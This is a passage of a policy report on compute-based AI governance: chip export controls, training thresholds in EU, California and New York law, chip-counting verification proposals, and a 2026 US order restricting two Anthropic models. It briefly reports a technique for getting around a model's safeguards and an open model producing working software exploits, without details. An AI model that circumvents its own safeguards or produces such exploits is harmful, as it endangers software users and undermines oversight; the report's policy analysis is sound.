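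A lost Chinese order also costs Nvidia little while other customers are waiting for the same chips. The objection is stronger if supply catches up with demand. It is also stronger for American toolmakers, because the Chinese orders they lose can go to a competitor and help pay for its research. But lost revenue alone doesn't show that research has suffered, and Nvidia's total revenue has grown enormously under the controls.

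### "The LLM Mirage"

The most direct challenge concerns the military aim. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that US policy rests on a mistaken belief that an AI system's danger grows with the compute used to build it. In their view, officials used compute as a stand-in for danger because they could count it, then began treating the stand-in as the goal.

Their main evidence comes from military uses of AI. Ukraine's military runs AI models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which are roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200 chip. Someone in China has also assembled Zhousidun, a set of images for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Such software can help a cheap drone destroy a very expensive ship or tank, and it doesn't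 need a large data center.

The argument is strong for such weapons. If the Jetson Orin has one-fourteenth of the H200's speed, its TPP is about 1,130, well below 1,600, the lowest threshold on the control list, so the chip rules would not stop China from buying it for a drone. Lowering the threshold enough to cover it would also cover many chips for cars, robots and home computers, and BIS already struggles to police a few large data center products.

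Gupta and Reddie show that some important military AI needs little compute, but not that all of it does. Cyberattacks are the clearest counterexample. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker in cyber abilities than the newest American models, so a lead in large models may bring a military advantage. But the controls did not stop China from building a model with a dangerous cyber ability. In tests described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

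The two battlefield examples are also not enough to tell how much of China's military AI depends on small models. A dataset of warship images is proof that someone saw the possibility of a weapon, but it isn't proof that a navy has a working one. Analyzing satellite pictures of a whole ocean, or running thousands of AI agents to search for software flaws, could take far more chips than guiding one drone.

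As an alternative, Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponization by intent and demonstrated ability. Independent evaluators would test combinations of data, algorithms and hardware on dangerous tasks, such as writing a working cyberattack or recognizing targets in poor images, and the results would determine the export thresholds. This would tie the rules more closely to evidence of harm than a limit on chip speed does. It would work best for models and chips that American evaluators can obtain. China's military won't submit its targeting software for testing, and export officials still need something to measure when a server is about to be shipped. Gupta and Reddie accept a role for compute thresholds, and their paper is a better argument against relying on chip controls alone than against having them.

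### Why the effect is so hard to measure

To measure the effect of the controls, a researcher would need to know what China would have achieved without them, and no similar country was exempt from the rules to serve as a comparison. Comparing trends before and after the controls began in October 2022 is unreliable, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and demand for AI chips soared everywhere. Any change in Chinese AI since then could reflect both the controls and the boom.

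The controls also kept changing, with different rules for the H800, the H20 and the H200 at different times. Buyers stockpiled chips when they expected tighter rules, so the effects appeared later. The Chinese government then discouraged purchases that the US government had approved, so a shortage in 2026 may be partly a result of China's own policy.

Chip diversion makes a Chinese success even harder to interpret. Moonshot has been accused of training Kimi K3 partly on restricted American chips in other countries, such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. If they are true, Kimi K3 is evidence of a gap in enforcement, which suggests that tighter enforcement would help. Otherwise, it is evidence that a Chinese company can build a strong model with the hardware the rules allow, which tighter enforcement would not prevent.

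The military aim is the hardest to assess, because nobody can count the weapons China didn't build for lack of chips the way Waymo's researchers can count injuries per mile. If there is no war, supporters and critics can still disagree about whether the controls helped prevent one or the danger never existed.

ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Requiring them to report it would narrow the largest uncertainty in the estimate of China's compute. It wouldn't reveal how the Chinese military uses its share, but Congress could decide on the controls with a better idea of how many chips they keep out of Chinese hands.

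## How else do governments use computing power to govern AI?

Export controls limit who can get computing power. Governments also use it to decide which AI developers must report on the safety of their models, and they spend public money to build more of it. Some researchers want countries to count each other's chips to check that nobody is breaking an international agreement on AI.

The reporting laws place duties on a model's developer when the number of operations used to train the model exceeds a set amount, called a training compute threshold. The TPP limits in the export rules apply instead to a chip's speed. A developer can cross a training threshold with slow chips by running them for longer.

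### Estimating training operations

For many language models, a simple formula gives the number of operations:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it trains on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend the formula for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more operations per parameter.

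Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

An Austrian regulator arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The figure is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use. To reach 10²⁶, Meta would have had to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens.

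A developer can also estimate the total computation by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of H100 use for this model. If the chips ran at 50 percent of their peak, as the Commission assumes in its examples, the result is 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 45 percent more than the formula gives. The chips probably achieved less than that share. The European Commission (2025) lets developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent. The choice of method doesn't change which thresholds Llama crosses, but it could for a model close to one.

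### What each threshold triggers

The EU's AI Act sets two thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. A model that can generate text, images or video normally counts as "general-purpose" above 10²³ operations. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and so poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of open models are not exempt from these duties.

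The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the compute threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

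California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly about transparency. Both define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An example is a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public may never see.

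| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
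| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The details for the two states come from the texts of their laws, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026). California's start date comes from the law firm Alston & Bird. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but only $1 million for a violation in California.

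The Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On August 29, 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about how developers secure and monitor their models. More than 30 companies received requests because they had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

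### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Digital Magazin makes the most common objection, that an efficient model below the threshold can be more dangerous than an inefficient one above it. This problem grows as algorithms improve. By the estimates described earlier, the compute needed for a given ability falls at least threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match Llama 3.1 405B two years later with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU threshold.

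Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers, creates a similar gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer counts the operations used to generate those answers, unless they are publicly available, but not the operations used to train the better model, which may be far more numerous. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The final law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, has no such clause.

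Current laws count some of the computation done after initial training, so another objection, that thresholds miss it, is only partly true. California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after it has learned to predict text. The EU counts all computation meant to improve a model before release, including computation used to generate private training data that the developer later discards. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments, which don't directly make the model more capable.

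None of the three laws counts the computation done when people use a model. Many recent models do better on hard problems when they can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. A model that writes a million tokens to solve a problem uses roughly a thousand times as much compute as one that writes a thousand, but the compute used to train it stays the same. A company could therefore make a system considerably more capable without bringing it closer to a threshold.

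Supporters reply that a threshold only selects models for closer scrutiny. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, summarizing the report by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, describes compute as a useful proxy for deciding which systems need extra testing before release. The tests then show whether a model is dangerous. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test.

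This is a good answer when a threshold catches a harmless model, because the developer loses some time and money but can still release it, whereas a seller wrongly refused an export license loses the whole sale. The answer is weaker for a dangerous model below the threshold, because it may never get a close look. The EU can designate such a model, but only if someone notices it. California and New York have no equivalent power, and their revenue test means that a developer with $400 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a risk plan, however capable its model is.

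Thresholds also cover more models as developers use more compute. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to spare local companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it, and can do so without new legislation. But in April 2026 it still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A higher threshold would reduce paperwork for models that are no longer unusual, but it would also miss more small, efficient models.

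The states have changed other parts of their rules more than the computing threshold. Apart from distilled models, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered only models with compute costs above $100 million, with fines of up to $30 million. The final version replaced the cost test with California's revenue test and cut the fines by 90%. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which is difficult today because they rely largely on what the developer discloses.

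### Paying for more compute

Governments subsidize chip factories to move production to places they consider safe. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for factories in the United States. TSMC won $6.6 billion of it for its plants in Arizona. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned federal support for Intel into an investment, paying $8.9 billion for about a tenth of the company. A tax credit also covers 35 percent of the cost of qualifying factories and equipment, up from 25 percent before 2026. The subsidies also support the export controls, because companies that accept them generally can't expand advanced chip production in China for ten years.

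Public computing facilities serve researchers and small companies that can't afford large clusters. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. It is big for a university machine but provides only about 0.03 percent of the world's AI computing power. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centers with around 100,000 advanced chips each. SB 53 also provides for a public cluster, CalCompute, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

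A government that owns a computing cluster can favor projects the market neglects, such as safety research, but this gives it little control over a dangerous private project.

### Could countries verify an agreement by counting chips?

Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit or ban the training of very powerful AI. The proposals rely on hardware for enforcement because, according to supporters of compute controls, chips are easier to find and count than software. The Leverhulme Centre compares chips to nuclear materials. Each of the sensitive products that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

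*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and divides enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, making sure monitored chips aren't used for anything forbidden, and finding chips that a country has hidden.

To track new chips, inspectors would visit the factories that make them and check how many they produce. A registry would then record each chip's location from the factory to a monitored data center. Seven of the eight proposals include such a registry, but only three include factory inspections. Without inspections, the registry would depend on what manufacturers declared.

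Five of the proposals would also require operators to report how they use their chips. Inspectors could check these reports by measuring power and network traffic or by rerunning part of a declared training job to see if the results match. If doubts remained, they could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten think methods like these could work, at least technically, because the inspectors would already know where the chips are.

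Finding hidden chips is the hardest problem. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building that size. One automated system for reading satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units on a data center with 1,000 H100s resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if a government were actively hiding it.

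The size of a hidden site determines how quickly someone could break the agreement. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A site with 1,000 would take the same time to perform 10²⁴, the strictest training limit in any of the proposals. Two other proposals would allow up to 10²⁷. A high limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it will prevent less as algorithms improve.

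Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They assess only whether enforcement is technically possible, leaving out consumer graphics cards and how the United States and China would check each other's inspections. Political objections could block an agreement well before technical limits do. The Dutch already object to American control over ASML's sales, and the proposals depend on rival powers letting foreign inspectors into their data centers.

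Some parts of an international system for governing AI computing power exist, but only as national or private efforts. The United States and its allies control exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Researchers use satellite images and public records to catalog large data centers. EU developers must document the computing power they use in training. Nvidia is starting to require some foreign customers to use software that reports where their chips are. There is no international chip registry, no international inspection system for chip factories and no treaty limiting the computing power used in training.

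| Instrument | Aim | Measure | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Limit the military and AI capabilities of rival countries | Chip speed, performance density and memory bandwidth; computing power rented to restricted companies | BIS | In force |
| EU training threshold | Select models for risk assessment | More than 10²⁵ training operations | European Commission | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
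| California and New York thresholds | Make developers disclose catastrophic risks | More than 10²⁶ training operations, plus revenue for most duties | State attorneys general; in New York, also a financial services office | California in force; New York from January 2027 |
| Chip factory subsidies | Move production to safer places | Money invested and factories built | Agencies that award the money | Under way in the United States |
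| Public computing facilities | Give researchers and small companies access | Chips and computing time | Public funding bodies | Some operating; EU gigafactories and CalCompute planned |
| International verification | Enforce limits on AI development | Number, location and use of chips | None | Proposed |

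## Where do the three domains overlap, and should one law cover them?

The rules for chips, chatbots and cars sometimes overlap. BIS, which licenses chip exports, also decides whose software may run in American cars. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreigners' access to two AI models. Several governments have also blocked foreign chatbots because of where users' data goes.

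### Chinese software in American cars

In January 2025 BIS banned certain Chinese and Russian technology from cars sold in the United States. Many new cars have cameras, microphones and an internet connection. According to BIS's *Connected Vehicles*, companies from the two countries may have to share data from American cars or allow remote access to them. The rule is meant to prevent spying and sabotage, which could affect a whole fleet at once.

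The connected vehicles rule covers the systems that connect a car to outside networks and the software in automated driving systems. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, and carmakers must certify compliance every year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New import ban on connected vehicles with Chinese or Russian components*. Since March 17, 2026, a carmaker has needed authorization to use covered software that a Chinese or Russian company designed or supplied, DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) explains. Software from before that date is exempt unless such a company maintains or alters it afterward. A carmaker with close enough ties to either country can't sell new cars with these systems in the United States even if it builds the cars there, ABC News (2025) reported.

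The chip controls keep American technology out of China, whereas this rule keeps Chinese technology off American roads. It also has a different legal basis, the emergency economic powers that presidents use for sanctions. BIS published a proposal before issuing the rule, which it doesn't have to do for chip rules. It then left heavier trucks for a later rule because their supply chain was too complex, according to Trucking Dive.

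The BIS rule applies in addition to safety regulation. BIS looks at who wrote the software and who controls that company, while NHTSA and California look at how the car behaves. Software written in California that drives into closed work zones would therefore not need BIS authorization, but Chinese driving software with a perfect safety record would.

Waymo has to satisfy all three authorities. Zeekr, a Chinese company, builds the van for Waymo's newest robotaxi, and Waymo adds its own driving system in the United States. The BIS rule covers even American companies that only install driving software in finished cars, according to Hogan Lovells' *US BIS final rule prohibits imports*.

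*S. 4429* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Bernie Moreno and Democrat Elissa Slotkin, would write a ban into statute, so a later administration could not lift it on its own. The bill would also cover resale.

### A license for a model's weights

For a time, export law also covered the models trained on advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created entry 4E091 for model weights. Officials wanted to keep the most advanced models from people who might use them for biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

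The entry applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers kept the weights private. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes its exemptions:

- Published weights needed no license.
- A private model built on published weights was exempt if the additional training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher.
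- A private model was exempt if its developer had used less computation than the developer of the largest published model.

Because of the last exemption, the threshold would have risen as open models grew. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an American company could have exported a private one trained with 2 × 10²⁶. When BIS issued the rule, it believed no existing model met the conditions but expected some would soon.

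Exports to most countries faced a presumption of denial. The entry also covered models that foreigners trained abroad on controlled chips. A Chinese company would have needed a US license even to give its own model to another company in China, according to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025).

BIS never enforced the entry. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the press release announcing that BIS would not enforce the Diffusion Rule was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. On November 19, 2026, BIS removed entry 4E091 and the related foreign direct product rule, as Holland & Knight explains, so the export regulations no longer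 list model weights as a controlled item.

### Why weights are harder to control than chips

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer it in about 13 minutes. By contrast, the smugglers in the Taiwanese case had to get 130 servers past customs, which caught 56.

A diverted server is missing from the warehouse, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original file unchanged, so the owner may never find out, as SecurityWeek notes. The damage is also harder to contain, because one stolen file can supply any number of users, while a stolen server adds only its own capacity. Nor can a government recall weights that a developer has published.

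The Diffusion Rule tried to slow copying down. BIS (2025) required companies in its trusted data center program to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast information could leave through each connection. Any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months had to use a narrow interface that the company had checked against theft. For a one-terabyte model, that speed is

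10¹² bytes ÷ (1.58 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes a second.

A popular chatbot sends out more text than that, so it would have needed the protected interface. Customs officers can't check these computer security measures at a border. Chip controls can still limit the damage after a model is stolen, because running thousands of copies takes a lot of hardware.

### The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

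On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

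*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), published in Lawfare, criticized the new export controls in response to this measure. Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5 on June 26, and Commerce ended it for both models on June 30 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

Entry 4E091, from the 2025 rule, controlled the weights but let customers use a model over the internet. The June letter went further by treating that use as an export, despite BIS's long-standing advice on remote access. Commerce cited its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the military intelligence concern, given the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws, but calls a license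 requirement for every foreigner in the world unprecedented.

The government was reportedly worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its evidence. But the order did not suit the problem, because it restricted only foreigners, and if the safeguards had failed, an American criminal could have exploited them as easily as a foreign one.

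Commerce may have used export law because it had no better way to compel the company. An executive order ten days earlier had set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the shutdown taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the next day. Z.ai must have trained that model well before the order, so the timing suggests clever marketing more than a new policy abroad. They also note that Chinese open models handle about 61 percent of the traffic among the leading models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. That figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Still, foreign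 leaders noticed the shutdown. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that French president Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that month that America could "turn off the switch" overnight.

One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Because the order has ended, a court may never decide the question. BIS can still impose license requirements by letter, and its November 2026 chip rule added another provision for doing so, as WilmerHale notes. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish the technical limits that concern it, so that all developers would know whether the requirements applied to them.

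### Blocking foreign chatbots

The app from the Chinese developer DeepSeek sends what users type to servers in China. Governments began to restrict it within weeks of its sudden success in January 2025.

| Government | What it did in early 2025 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Its data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Privacy |
| South Korea | Suspended new downloads for about two months | Privacy |
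| Australia | Removed the app from federal government devices | National security |
| Texas | Banned the app from state government devices | Chinese access to data |

The bans on government devices protect official information, but the public can still use DeepSeek on personal phones. Privacy orders also protect the public, and they can serve child safety. In 2023 the same Italian privacy authority acted against Replika, an American companion chatbot, partly because it didn't check users' ages. Italy's competition authority, which enforces consumer law, separately investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. One chatbot can therefore raise security, privacy and consumer questions.

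Even if the government blocks DeepSeek's app, an American company can download the model's weights and run them on its own servers. This keeps the company's data out of China, but any bias or hidden weakness in the model remains. Export law can also apply to what users type into the app, because an engineer who pastes in controlled chip designs is sending them out of the country.

### One AI law or several?

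The case for separate laws is that each harm needs its own evidence and remedies. An official deciding whether to license a chip sale may need secret intelligence about the buyer. A state that limits what chatbots tell children has to defend its reasons in open court, because the limits affect speech. If one agency did both jobs, it might apply the secrecy of chip licensing to chatbot rules. An agency covering all three domains would also need expertise in missile programs, adolescent psychology and braking distances.

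Others object that treating chips separately hides how much the United States already regulates AI. Sacha Alanoca and Maroussia Lévesque made this argument in an October 2025 Guardian essay, "Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI". In their view, the government intervenes heavily in what AI is built from, including chips, and the country looks hands-off only to people who think of AI regulation as rules for applications.

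The usual picture of AI regulation is incomplete. Graylin and Rosenwasser compare American, European and Chinese AI policy in a detailed table that covers child safety, liability and even the energy use of data centers, but has no row for chip exports or driverless cars. The table makes the United States look like the least regulated of the three, although its chip rules apply to factories in Taiwan and data centers in Malaysia. This is a reason to count chip controls as AI regulation, but a government can do that without combining its laws.

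Senators Blumenthal and Hawley came closer to a single law in 2023, when they outlined a plan for an independent body to license advanced AI models, along with export controls and protections for children. Two years later they introduced the GUARD Act, which deals only with chatbots and minors. It passed its committee unanimously, while their proposed licensing body has never come to a vote. Narrow bills are probably easier to pass because fewer groups oppose them.

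The best argument for a common regulator is that one model can have many uses. The same model might tutor a child, write software for a carmaker and find flaws in a power company's network, and few officials anywhere know how to test it. China's internet regulator reviews every public-facing generative AI service before release and had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They take this as evidence that an industry can still move fast when its products are reviewed before release. But the review also enforces political censorship, which is a reason to be wary of giving one agency control over every chatbot. And even in China, other ministries handle export licenses and vehicle approval.

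The June order strengthens the case for a law on testing the most capable models. Such a law could have set a standard of evidence, covered American and foreign users, and given Anthropic a way to appeal. It would not have needed to cover chip exports or robotaxis.

### How Europe divides the work

In the European Union, the AI Act applies alongside older laws on exports and vehicles, and national authorities make many of the decisions, although the EU is often said to have a single AI law.

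| Subject | Main EU law | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of sensitive chips and machines | Dual-Use Regulation | National licensing authorities |
| Driverless cars | Vehicle approval and safety regulations | National approval authorities, under EU rules |
| The most capable AI models | AI Act | European Commission |
| Chatbots | AI Act, data protection law, Digital Services Act | National authorities and the Commission |

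The Dual-Use Regulation sets a common list of goods that have both civilian and military uses, but each country issues its own licenses and can add controls, as the Netherlands did for ASML's machines. The AI Act excludes systems that are only for military or national security purposes. Cars remain under vehicle approval law and don't need a second approval under the AI Act, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes vehicle rules for AI safety components.

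Europe uses one law for different technologies where the harm is similar. From December 9, 2026, member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. The directive can apply to both a chatbot and a car's driving software, and it covers medically recognized psychological harm. It does little to keep smuggled chips from a foreign army, and Europe, like the United States, relies on export licenses for that.

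In Europe, a broad AI law coexists with separate export and vehicle laws. It is too early to say whether this arrangement protects people better, because the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

### Conflicts between separate laws

One company can still face contradictory requirements under separate laws. Suppose a carmaker finds a safety defect in Chinese software from 2025. NHTSA's rules require a prompt repair, and the supplier that wrote the code could probably fix it fastest. But if the supplier alters the software, the software loses its exemption from the connected-vehicle rule. BIS can grant an authorization, so the two agencies need a fast procedure for safety repairs.

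Age checks could create a similar conflict. If Congress passed the GUARD Act, a Chinese companion chatbot would have to verify its American users' ages, and might find it simplest to collect their identity documents. A child safety law would then give a foreign company the kind of personal data that security officials want to keep from it. The bill reduces that risk by letting companies rely on a bank or an app store, but Congress could go further and bar certain foreign companies from collecting the documents themselves.

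Agencies also need to share what they learn about models. A technique that gets around a model's safeguards against cyberattacks might also defeat its safeguards against encouraging self-harm. If Commerce learned of such a technique and told only the developer, California's attorney general would have no reason to check whether children were at risk. Commerce could keep classified details secret and still warn every regulator that relies on a safeguard when it fails.

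One agency also has to take the lead when a case falls under several laws. BIS could decide whether a foreign robotaxi's supplier is acceptable before NHTSA and the state spend months examining how the car drives. No American statute names a lead agency for a dangerous AI model.
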